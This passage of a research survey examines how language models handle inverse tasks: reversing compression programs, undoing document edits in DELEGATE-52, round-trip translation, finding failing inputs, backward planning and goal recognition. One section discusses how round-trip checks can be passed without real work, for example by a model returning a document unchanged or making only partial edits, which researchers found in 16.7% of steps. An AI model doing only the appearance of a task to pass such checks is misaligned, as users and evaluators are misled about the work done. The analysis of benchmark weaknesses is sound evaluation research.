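QwQ-32B never did worse when it had to reverse the program. Across QwQ-32B and the benchmark's two other reasoning models with at least 14 billion parameters, the score for reversing was higher in 18 of 24 comparisons, equal in 4 and lower in 2. Some models without reasoning training had trouble reversing. DeepSeek Coder 33B, for example, solved 9.6% of run-length compressions when it could follow the compressor and 0.8% when it had to reverse the decompressor.

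Maveli and colleagues suggest that, for run-length and arithmetic coding, reversing the decompressor is easier than simulating the compressor because the decompressor is simple. Recognition could also explain the result, since these are textbook methods and the prompt for run-length encoding includes its abbreviation, RLE. A model that recognises the method can ignore the code in the prompt and run the compressor it remembers from training. The inverse task then becomes a forward one that relies on memory, which the test seemed to exclude.

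In arithmetic coding, QwQ-32B was about twelve times as likely to compress correctly as to decompress correctly, at least when it could follow the code. Maveli and colleagues attribute this gap to the delicate calculations with many decimal places that decompression involves. But they also marked compression much more leniently, accepting any number within 0.001 of the right one.

The easiest input for arithmetic coding was "QWERTYUIOP". The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it with each character. This string has ten different letters and an end marker, each occurring once, so each character narrows the interval to one eleventh of its width. After three letters the width is $1/11^3 \approx 0.00075$, and the final answer lies inside that interval. A model that processed "QWE" correctly and then stopped could therefore pass by giving any number in the interval, but to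 decompress, it would have to recover all ten letters.

Some of the decompression questions were probably impossible to answer. Arithmetic coding loses no information in theory, but the benchmark's version stores its result as a 64-bit number, which can't hold enough information to identify longer texts, such as a configuration file of several dozen characters.

For Huffman coding, the difference comes from what the model receives. To decompress, it gets a list of each character's code and can look the codes up. To compress, which none of the 15 models ever managed, it has to count the characters, build the codes from scratch, and pack them into bytes.

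Maveli and colleagues conclude that the models lack the coherence to reason about code in both directions. Their main evidence, they say, is that models often pass the separate tasks but fail the round trip. However, their results give a rate for each task but not for the round trip. QwQ-32B solved 57.6% of run-length compressions and 53.2% of decompressions by following the code, so it could have solved both for between 11% and 53% of the texts.

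Two attempts to improve the scores had limited success. When QwQ-32B criticised and revised its own answers on arithmetic coding, the first revision helped, especially on the reversal tasks, but the second added little. Fine-tuning on step-by-step records of the programs raised most scores substantially. On LZW, the fine-tuned model solved 87.5% of compressions and 62.5% of decompressions, regardless of which program was in the prompt. Huffman compression stayed at 0%. The test sets appear to be very small (30.8% and 84.6%, for example, are 4 and 11 out of 13), so small differences in score mean little.

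The low scores show that these models often make mistakes when they follow a compression algorithm. They don't show that going backward is the main difficulty, since the best models did at least as well when reversing the code, or how larger models would do. Training models to reason clearly helps. QwQ-32B did much better overall than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same number of parameters and tokenizes text the same way. Given how well GPT-5.6 Sol follows ordinary programs, it would probably score far higher than any of the 15 models, but it might still fail on long texts or Huffman codes.

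### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Round trips can also test work that has no exact rule. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines whether people can trust a model to edit their files. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. It uses real documents and pairs each editing instruction with another that undoes it.

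One document is the ledger of the non-profit Hack Club. The model first has to split the ledger into files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, it gets those files and has to merge them into one ledger, ordered by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Nobody has to write out the correct split files, which saves a great deal of work across 52 fields.

Some edits can't be undone because they discard information. If a model rearranges the sections of a report, the new version doesn't show the old order. In such cases, the instructions require the model to save the missing information in an extra file, which in this example lists the sections in their original order. The edited report and the extra file together determine a single original.

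To compare the final document with the original, the researchers wrote a program for each field. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing 200 g to 0.2 kg doesn't. They tested 19 models, each on ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. The prompt also included other documents on related topics that the model didn't need. The table shows how much of the original survived for six of the models:

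| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost equal after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can miss large differences between models. Python code was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% to the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of the 52 fields.

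The losses after ten round trips are smaller than they would be if each trip lost the same proportion of the remaining content as the first. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have kept $0.968^{10}$, or 72%, of the content, and GPT 5.4 would have kept 56%. One reason for the difference is that most of the documents come with fewer than ten edits, so some edits are repeated, and repeating an edit does less harm than making a new one. In a separate experiment with one document set from each of 50 fields, GPT 5.4 kept 87% after ten round trips with the same edit and 67% when the edits varied.

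The damage was also uneven, with more than 80% of each model's total loss coming from single round trips that lost at least 10 points. Such a loss occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's. The better models still made these large mistakes, but less often and later.

Giving four of the GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code didn't help. GPT 5.4 kept 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them. Laban and colleagues note that their set-up was basic and that a better one might change this. Models have improved quickly on this test. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart, and GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, so newer models may well keep more.

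DELEGATE-52 reveals less about working backward than the name "round trip" suggests. While RoundTripCodeEval sometimes requires a model to find the inverse itself, DELEGATE-52 describes it in the instruction, so merging the files by date is just another editing job. The score also combines the two steps, so it can't show whether an error arose in making the edit or in undoing it, and there is no direction gap to measure. The test does measure how much of a document survives repeated editing.

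### Perfect round trips with a bad middle

Write $s$ for the original document, $F$ for what the model does when it makes the edit, and $B$ for what it does when it undoes it. A round trip only checks whether

$$B(F(s)) = s.$$

This holds if both steps are right. It also holds if the model returns the document unchanged both times.

Less obvious failures can also get full marks. Suppose a model splitting the Hack Club ledger puts a train ticket in the food file. An accountant who used that file would get the wrong total for food. But the merging step only has to put all the entries back in date order, so the ticket returns to its proper place and the error disappears. Many different ways of splitting the ledger, most of them wrong, merge into the same document.

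To see whether models were avoiding the work, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. They found that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of cases. In 16.7% of cases the attempt was only partial, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo. Even among round trips that scored at least 98%, 9.5% of the steps were partial. The researchers accept that this may inflate their scores, and that a high score doesn't mean the edit was good. They checked only whether the model had tried to follow the instruction, so they wouldn't have caught the misplaced train ticket this way.

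People who work on machine translation have long known about this flaw. Someone who can't read Finnish might check a Finnish translation by having a machine translate it back into English. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) describes early work in which bad translations came back perfect, such as those of the idiom "tit for tat". A system that translates such a phrase word for word can produce nonsense in the other language and still recover the right English by translating word for word again. In that work, the quality scores of translations barely correlated with the scores of their round trips.

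Oksanen's own experiment shows that a better return step can make the check worse. He took manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages and planted 5,332 errors in the translations. For example, a service due after 30 hours became due after 300, and "must" became "should". A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the faulty sentences back into English. Of the errors other than deleted conditions, 87% were still visible in the English.

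He then fine-tuned the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality rose, but only 67% of the errors were now visible. For weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must", the figure fell from 94% to 30%. The model had learned the usual English wording of these manuals, so it tended to write the usual sentence instead of translating the one it was given. After fine-tuning, 21.1% of its translations of the unaltered text matched the English manual word for word, up from 1.3%.

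The model could restore the original without reading the translation carefully. This surface mapping makes a round trip look better, whereas the surface mappings in the earlier tests caused errors on inverse tasks. It could also affect DELEGATE-52, whose documents come from the internet. A model that remembers one of them from training might repair damage that it would leave in a private file.

The remedy is to check the intermediate result as well as the final one. CRUXEval and RoundTripCodeEval can do this because a computer produces the right answer for every step. Oksanen trained a second copy of the model to compare each translation directly with the English, and it caught 90% of the same errors, up from 22% before training. In document editing, checking the intermediate result would require a correct version of every edited file, and Laban and colleagues used round trips to avoid preparing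 those versions.

### Finding an input that breaks a program

Another test starts from a program known to be wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 faulty solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model gets the problem and the faulty program, and it has to find a valid input for which the program gives the wrong output. It can write code to generate the input, which the researchers check by running both the faulty program and a correct one on it.

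The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs when it got no examples. Three worked examples raised this only to 8.9%, and being able to run code didn't help. The researchers estimate that the same model could solve 48.7% of the problems from scratch. They conclude that finding a fault in a solution can be harder for a model than producing a correct one.

They call REFUTE an "inverse benchmark", mainly because it reverses the usual job: the model attacks a solution instead of writing one. There is also a more literal sense in which it is an inverse. Let $P$ be the faulty program and $P^*$ a correct one, and define

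$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(x) \neq P^*(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } P(x) = P^*(x). \end{cases}$$

The model then has to find any preimage of 1 under $g$. This requires searching an enormous set of inputs for one of the few that expose the mistake, but it doesn't require undoing anything that $P$ does.

The 40-point difference between 48.7% and 8.6% is therefore not a direction gap. Sinha and colleagues didn't test the matching forward task, which would be to give the model an input and ask whether the faulty program handles it correctly. The 48.7% is also an estimate based on the model's contest rating and the problems' difficulty ratings, not a score on the problems themselves.

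The choice of programs widens the difference further. The researchers favoured submissions that had passed many tests before failing, especially those that had passed every official test before another contestant found a fault. They also removed 58 programs that failed on randomly generated inputs. These choices make sense for a hard test of finding faults, but they make only that side of the comparison harder.

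Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail because they don't know the right answers and so can't tell when the program is wrong. With a correct solution in the prompt, o3-mini's score rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so most of the difficulty must have another cause. Automatic search helped some models more. DeepSeek-V3 found a failing input for 2.4% of the programs when it answered directly, and for 15.1% when it wrote a generator of random inputs and a computer compared the outputs of the program and the correct solution until they differed.

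That is automated guess-and-check and involves no reversal. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

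## Planning back from the goal and inferring goals from actions

Someone making a plan can start from either the initial situation or the goal, whereas a computer runs a program in a fixed order. In research on planning, a state describes the situation at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. An action's preconditions must hold before anyone can carry it out, and its effects are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a final state that meets a given condition, called the goal.

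*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which one hand moves coloured blocks around a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

A planner working backward starts with the last action, which here is to put orange on red, and finds what must be true just before it. The hand must be holding orange, and nothing may be on top of red. Red is already clear, so only the first condition is missing. Picking up orange requires an empty hand and nothing on top of orange, but yellow is on top of it. The plan is therefore to lift yellow off orange, put it on the table, pick up orange and put it on red. GPT-4's plan had two more actions, which moved red from blue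 to the table. It still reached the goal, but working backward would not have produced those actions, because they satisfy no missing precondition.

Working backward can also shorten the search. In a tree where every state leads to three new ones, there are $3^4 = 81$ paths of four steps from the start, and a forward search may have to try them all. Each state in a tree has only one predecessor, so a backward search from the goal follows a single path. But if many states lead to the goal and few lead away from the start, searching forward is easier.

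### Asking a model to plan from the other end

In planning, the inverse can therefore be the easier direction, and researchers can calculate how much easier. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, did this for three kinds of problem:

- In graph planning, the model gets a list of 10 or 12 numbered nodes and their connections, and has to find the shortest path between two of them. Connections work both ways in undirected graphs and one way in directed graphs.
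- In array transformation, it has to turn one list of numbers into another using functions such as "reverse" and "repeat". For example, [0, 1, 3] becomes [1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 3] by shifting right, reversing and repeating.
- The third is Blocksworld with four blocks.

They measured the difficulty of each direction by counting the steps of a breadth-first search, which tries all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on. GPT-4o generally did better in a direction when the search was shorter. This confirms that the direction gap is affected by a problem's inherent difficulty, which the researchers could measure here without using a language model.

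However, GPT-4o planned worse backward than forward, even at similar levels of difficulty. In the backward condition, it saw the same problem but had to write the plan from the goal to the start. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because models generate text from left to right and train on text that mostly describes plans in forward order.

Their remedy is to flip the problem by swapping the start and the goal and reversing any one-way connections. GPT-4o plans forward in the flipped problem and then reverses the plan, so that "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red". This works only if every action can be undone.

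The table gives success rates, averaged over the settings within each kind of problem. GPT-4o wrote up to six plans per problem and checked them itself before choosing one. In the last column, each attempt used either the original or the flipped problem, chosen at random.

| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Original or flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undirected graphs | 87.5% | 76.5% | 87.8% | 94.8% |
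| Directed graphs | 68.3% | 29.7% | 68.2% | 85.0% |
| Arrays | 67.5% | 62.2% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Blocksworld | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

Planning backward and planning forward in the flipped problem both mean searching from the original goal. Flipping closed the gap on graphs, so GPT-4o could search from that end, and its difficulty was mainly with the backward format.

The undirected graphs give the clearest evidence, because flipping them leaves the list of connections the same and only swaps the labels "initial" and "goal". GPT-4o still scored 11 points higher when told to go from the initial node to the goal than when told to go from the goal to the initial node.

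On directed graphs, flipping the problem also makes it easier to read. The original list has lines such as "Node 0 points to nodes 7, 9", so to go backward from node 9, the model has to search the whole list for lines that mention 9. When GPT-4o flipped the problem, it rewrote the list so that the line for node 9 showed all the nodes that originally pointed to it. The harder look-ups in the original list may explain much of the 39-point gap on directed graphs.

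Flipping was less successful in Blocksworld, where the goal is often incomplete. The goal "red on orange" doesn't specify where the other blocks should be, so GPT-4o had to invent a complete arrangement to start from.

Ren and colleagues report that combining the two versions improved success by 4% to 24% over planning forward only. In their table, the gains are 3 to 17.5 percentage points, apart from one array setting that was already at 99%. Some of the gain comes from having more varied plans to choose from. On graphs, mixing forward plans with ordinary backward plans also beat forward planning alone, even though the backward plans were worse. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o made the same illegal move in every forward attempt and avoided it only in the flipped version.

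GPT-4o also had some ability to tell which direction was easier. It chose the direction with the shorter search 78.5% of the time on undirected graphs and 60.5% of the time on directed ones. Guessing would give about 50% in both cases.

### A task that is easy only in reverse

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models on their own path-star task to control which direction the models saw in training. A path-star graph has a start node with several separate arms, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model gets the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from one to the other.

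Suppose the start is 4, the arms are 4→9→2 and 4→7→5, and the goal is 5. The answer is 4, 7, 5. The only hard step is writing the 7, because choosing it over 9 requires working out which arm ends at 5. In reverse, the answer is 5, 7, 4, and each step only requires finding the node that points to the one just written.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such graphs with the answer in one order or the other, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with paths of five nodes:

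| Number of arms | Guessing an arm | Trained start to goal | Trained goal to start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% |

A smaller transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, showed the same pattern with up to ten arms. With 20 arms, both failed in either order.

The models trained from start to goal had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the one leading to the goal. During training, a model predicts each node after seeing the correct nodes before it. Once it has seen 4 and 7, it can predict 5 by looking up where 7 leads, without using the goal. The researchers tested for this shortcut by starting the models on a random arm. With up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not the goal was there.

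The shortcut also makes the choice of arm harder to learn. To choose correctly, a model has to trace the arm back from the goal in several steps before it writes anything. It could have learned those steps by predicting the later nodes in the answer, but it has already learned to predict them with the shortcut. The only training signal left is whether the first choice was right, so a partly correct trace gets no credit. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that first choice, it still did no better than guessing.

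The models trained to write the path from goal to start had also learned a one-step look-up, but in the other direction, which was enough because a path back from the goal has no forks. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about the reversed task. A model can therefore score near-perfectly in reverse without being able to plan, because writing the answer in that order removes the need to.

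With different training, a model can learn to work backward while still writing its answer forward. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On graphs with two arms, models given ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they were trained on. Models trained to predict just two tokens ahead reached 100% with 500,000 examples, although they still wrote one token at a time in the test.

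In a simplified two-layer model, the first layer attended to the goal, and the second found the node that points to it. The researchers proved that this backward tracing emerges on the smallest path-star graphs, and they saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer model with five arms. This is better evidence of a backward procedure than the reversed answers are, because the model had to find the right arm before writing any of it.

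The failure on path-star graphs thus depends on combining next-token training with answers in forward order, much as it does when a model learns a fact in only one direction. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) also got ordinary left-to-right models to solve the task by changing the training. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text. A model that thinks before answering could also avoid the failure by writing the path backward in its thinking and then copying it out in forward order.

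### How well models plan in the usual direction

PlanBench tests eight abilities related to planning, mostly in Blocksworld and a delivery puzzle called Logistics. A model has to find a plan, find an optimal plan, check a plan, predict the result of a sequence of actions, recognise a reworded goal, reuse part of an earlier plan, replan after an unexpected change, and extend the pattern of an example plan to a new problem. None of these tasks requires planning backward from the goal or inferring a goal from actions.

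GPT-4 found a working plan for 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems and correctly predicted the result of a given sequence of actions for 31.8%. Its planning score rose to only 76.8% when the prompt included a plan for the same problem with the goal's conditions in a different order, although copying that plan would have been enough.

PlanBench also has versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects and actions. The rules are unchanged, so a conventional planning program does equally well with the original and replacement names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. None of the earlier models tested in the paper had reached 5% with misleading names.

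At least one newer model has nearly solved these problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them with disguised names. Without help from a planning program, it scored between 96.8% and 99.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 7.3% to 49.3% on the same sets, below the smaller GPT-5-mini's average of 76.6%, probably because GPT-5.4 did little thinking in this test.

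PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 much harder tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and used a program to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152.

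The best models can therefore plan well without relying on familiar words. They may still recognise a familiar puzzle by its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for four of the eight kinds of task. But it lost only one to four tasks in each of the other four kinds. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which works for any arrangement and needs very little search.

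### Inferring the goal from the actions

A planner is given a goal and has to find the actions. In goal recognition, an observer sees some of the actions and has to infer the goal. Someone who lifts the yellow block off the orange one may want to put either of them on the red block. In the example of Kael and his fruit, there was no way to check his goal. Here the researchers know the answer because they chose the goal before generating the actions, and they give the solver a list of candidate goals.

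Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four models this way, without examples or extra training. The problems came from a simple set about campus activities, a delivery puzzle, a puzzle about dockyard robots, and Blocksworld. They had about 14 candidate goals on average, from 2 in the campus set to 20 in Blocksworld. The models were given between 10% and 100% of the actions, always in their original order.

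Each model had to assign a probability to every candidate goal, and its answer was the candidate with the highest probability, or all the tied candidates if there was a tie. An answer counted as accurate if it included the true goal. This rewards a model for naming many candidates, so Gusmão and colleagues also measured precision, under which an accurate answer with four candidates scores only a quarter of a point.

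They compared the models with a conventional method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The method picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. The table gives accuracy first and precision second:

| Actions shown | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 44.8 / 39.4 | 67.3 / 27.6 | 47.3 / 14.9 | 44.3 / 16.4 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
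| 50% | 69.0 / 63.7 | 76.7 / 54.3 | 45.5 / 32.1 | 36.4 / 22.6 | 6.8 / 6.3 |
| 100% | 98.8 / 89.1 | 96.9 / 94.2 | 78.5 / 66.3 | 44.8 / 32.1 | 24.5 / 23.9 |

GPT-4o must have used some of the additional evidence when it was shown more of the actions, though much less than GPT-OSS-20B did. Its accuracy barely changed between 10% and 100% of the actions, but it named about four candidates per problem at 10% and about two at 100%, so it was right about as often with half as many guesses. Gusmão and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they conclude from the steady accuracy that GPT-4o relied on its knowledge of the world and failed to use the evidence.

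World knowledge could help a model infer a goal from little evidence, since some goals are more plausible than others. In the campus problems, which use everyday vocabulary, GPT-4o's answer always included the right goal, but there were only two candidates and it often named both. Disguising the names would test the role of world knowledge directly, but Gusmão and colleagues leave that for later work.

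The differences between models may also reflect how much reasoning they did. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The required format put the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason before answering had to give its probabilities without writing out any reasoning first.

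The prompt also left out the fact that some actions might be missing. A sequence with missing actions can look impossible, for example when someone puts down a block they never picked up. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes labeled such a sequence impossible and gave no answer, and in one case GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same probability.

The scores with all the actions shown are weak evidence of inverse reasoning, because a solver can carry out the actions in order and check which goal the final state meets, which is a forward task. Goal inference is an inverse problem only when actions are missing, and then several goals may fit equally well. With only 10% of the actions shown, even the landmark method was right less than half the time.

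Gusmão and colleagues say that models which plan almost as well as conventional programs, such as GPT-5.4, collapse at goal recognition. But they didn't test any model's planning on the same problems, so their results can't be used to measure the gap between the two abilities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored low on PlanBench, which also makes it doubtful that the model could plan that well under similar conditions.

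There is much less evidence on planning than on facts or mathematics. Most evidence on backward planning in released models comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested three OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. The path-star experiments are better controlled, but they use small models and artificial graphs.

Better tests would not be hard to build. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use a program that generates planning problems along with step-by-step searches from either the start or the goal, but they trained models only on the searches from the start.

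## Using inverse problems to train models and check answers

Training a model on inverse problems can help explain why it failed them. If a little training closes the gap between its forward and inverse accuracy, the model probably lacked practice more than ability. If the training also raises accuracy on forward problems, the two directions must share something, such as a grasp of how the quantities in a problem depend on one another. Both inferences require a comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on forward problems, since more training of any kind may help.

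### Early training experiments

In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 395,000 questions with worked solutions, made from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. About 110,000 of the questions were inverse problems, and the rest were forward problems with new solutions or new wording. In one original problem, James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 per pound, and pays $110. The inverse replaces the 5 with $x$ and gives the 110, either by stating that James paid 110 or by keeping the original question and adding that its answer is 110.

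In one experiment, they controlled for the amount of data. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 80,000 forward solutions, and it scored 59.6% on ordinary GSM8K problems. They then measured the effect of adding 20,000 more examples of a single kind. More forward solutions raised the score by 0.1 points and reworded questions by 0.4, while the two kinds of inverse problem raised it by 2.3 and 2.6.

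This is fairly weak evidence that practice on inverse problems helps with forward ones. The test has 1,319 problems, so 2.6 points is about 34 of them, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to variety, because the kinds of question that differed most from the existing ones helped most. If they are right, another unfamiliar kind of forward question might have worked just as well.

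Guo and colleagues later tested several versions of the same Llama 2 model on their reversed GSM8K problems. They also tried a training objective of their own, described below. The last column shows the reversed score divided by the forward score.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K reversed | Reversed ÷ forward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No mathematical fine-tuning | 13.7% | 7.0% | 51% |
| GSM8K solutions | 46.0% | 21.7% | 47% |
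| GSM8K solutions, new objective | 52.1% | 25.7% | 49% |
| WizardMath (other machine-generated problems) | 56.7% | 25.9% | 46% |
| MetaMath | 65.0% | 50.0% | 77% |
| MetaMath, new objective | 68.0% | 55.7% | 82% |

WizardMath's training raised forward accuracy well above that of the model trained on GSM8K solutions, but it barely helped with the reversed problems. MetaMath's training more than doubled the reversed score and cut the gap between forward and reversed accuracy from 24 points to 15. Fewer errors per step probably explain only part of this improvement. If the reversed problems took twice as many steps, a forward accuracy of 65% would imply a reversed accuracy of about 42%, and MetaMath's model scored 50%. Guo and colleagues also wrote their reversed problems as ordinary questions without an $x$, so the model wasn't just recognising a format. But MetaMath has over 50 times as many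 training examples as GSM8K, so these scores don't show how much practice the improvement required.

The new objective makes a model fill in missing steps of a worked solution. The solution to the fruit problem has four steps: Morisette has 13 fruits, Kael has 10 apples and 4 oranges, Kael has 14 fruits, and together they have 27. During training, the model might have to produce the first and third steps while seeing the second and fourth. It would then write 5 + 8 = 13 with 13 + 14 = 27 already in view. This resembles the blank-filling that helped models reverse facts. Guo and colleagues added it to ordinary next-token training:

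$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \alpha L_{\text{missing steps}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second task and worked best at 0.4.

With the same problems and solutions, the objective raised the forward score by 6.1 points and the reversed score by 4.0. The gap between them grew slightly, so there is little sign that the model learned to reverse problems in particular. Each solution also provided two training tasks instead of one. A control in which the model predicted missing steps from only the earlier steps would show whether seeing the later ones mattered.

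*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea beyond mathematics with a method called RevThink. For each training question, a large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a solution, an inverse question, and a solution to the inverse question. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, learned to produce all three. When tested, they answered only forward questions.

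The most useful comparison is with models trained instead on a second forward solution to each question, which took only slightly less training text. RevThink's average over eight collections was 5.7 points higher for Mistral and 4.5 points higher for Gemma. But on GSM8K the differences were +1.8 and −0.2, and much of the average gain came from two collections. On questions about dates, Mistral gained 21 points and Gemma gained 2. On problems about tables, Mistral gained 6 and Gemma gained 19. Without those two, the average gains are 3.1 and 2.5 points. It isn't obvious why a general ability to reason backward would help one model so much with dates and the other so little.

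When Chen and colleagues trained a model only to answer inverse questions, its accuracy on forward questions sometimes fell below that of the same model without this training. They suspect the inverse questions were too different from the test. Skill at inverse problems therefore doesn't automatically carry over to forward ones, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found with their invented arithmetic.

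Forward practice, however, helped considerably with inverse problems. On the reversed GSM8K problems from Guo and colleagues, a model scored 17.4% before training, 29.0% after training on two forward solutions per question, and 32.1% after RevThink. Forward practice alone therefore produced about four fifths of RevThink's improvement. Even the highest score was little more than half of what either RevThink model scored on ordinary GSM8K problems.

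### Reversed problems against repeated ones

Zhao and colleagues found that reversing problems made them harder for some models and easier for others. They also used the reversed problems for reinforcement learning, training four models on 1,000 GSM8K training problems and one reversal of each. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the original 1,000 problems, each included twice. In both cases, a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training made the solutions that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

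They then tested all the models on ordinary forward problems. The table shows how many points higher a model scored after training with reversals than after training with duplicates:

| Model | GSM8K | MGSM | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +2.3 | +5.3 | −1.9 | +1.7 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
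| Mistral-7B | −0.2 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.0 | −0.4 | +2.3 | +0.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 |

Zhao and colleagues count 17 wins for reversal in 24 comparisons, although their published scores show 18 wins, a tie and five losses. The average difference is 0.9 points, and seven of the wins are by less than a point. The AIME comparison uses 28 problems with ten answers to each, so one more correct answer out of 280 raises the score by about 0.4 points.

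If each comparison were a coin toss, at least 17 wins in 24 would happen about 3% of the time. But the six scores for each model come from the same pair of training runs, so one lucky run can produce several wins. Counting four comparisons, one per model, is safer. Reversal did better on average in all four, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16.

The choice of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, adds more noise. For each collection, Zhao and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on that same collection. This makes both kinds of training look better than they are, without favouring either. They also report no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary. A small benefit seems more likely than not, but the results don't clearly exceed the noise.

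Even if the benefit is real, it might come from the variety of problems rather than from reversal. One group of models trained on 2,000 different problems, while the other trained on 1,000 problems and their duplicates. Training on duplicates lowered scores by an average of 0.2 points compared with no training. A fairer comparison would replace the duplicates with 1,000 new forward problems, and GSM8K's training set has more than 6,000 that the experiment didn't use. The researchers also didn't report how the trained models did on reversed problems, so the experiment can't show whether training closed the gap.

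### Training on several kinds of inverse

In a September 2026 study, Liu and colleagues trained models to choose between forward and backward reasoning. They first fine-tuned the models on a mixture of forward and backward solutions, starting with the easier problems. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model had to begin each answer with a marker for one of the two modes. The model earned a reward for choosing the mode that seemed to suit the problem, according to a separate classifier. It also earned a reward for a correct answer, and a larger one if that answer was short.

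The model based on Qwen3-8B improved from 88.3% to 91.7% on the study's 300 inverse problems, a gain of ten problems. Fine-tuning contributed about two of the ten, and reinforcement learning contributed the rest. The model also improved by 0.9 to 2.4 points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, while its answers became 37.5% shorter on average.

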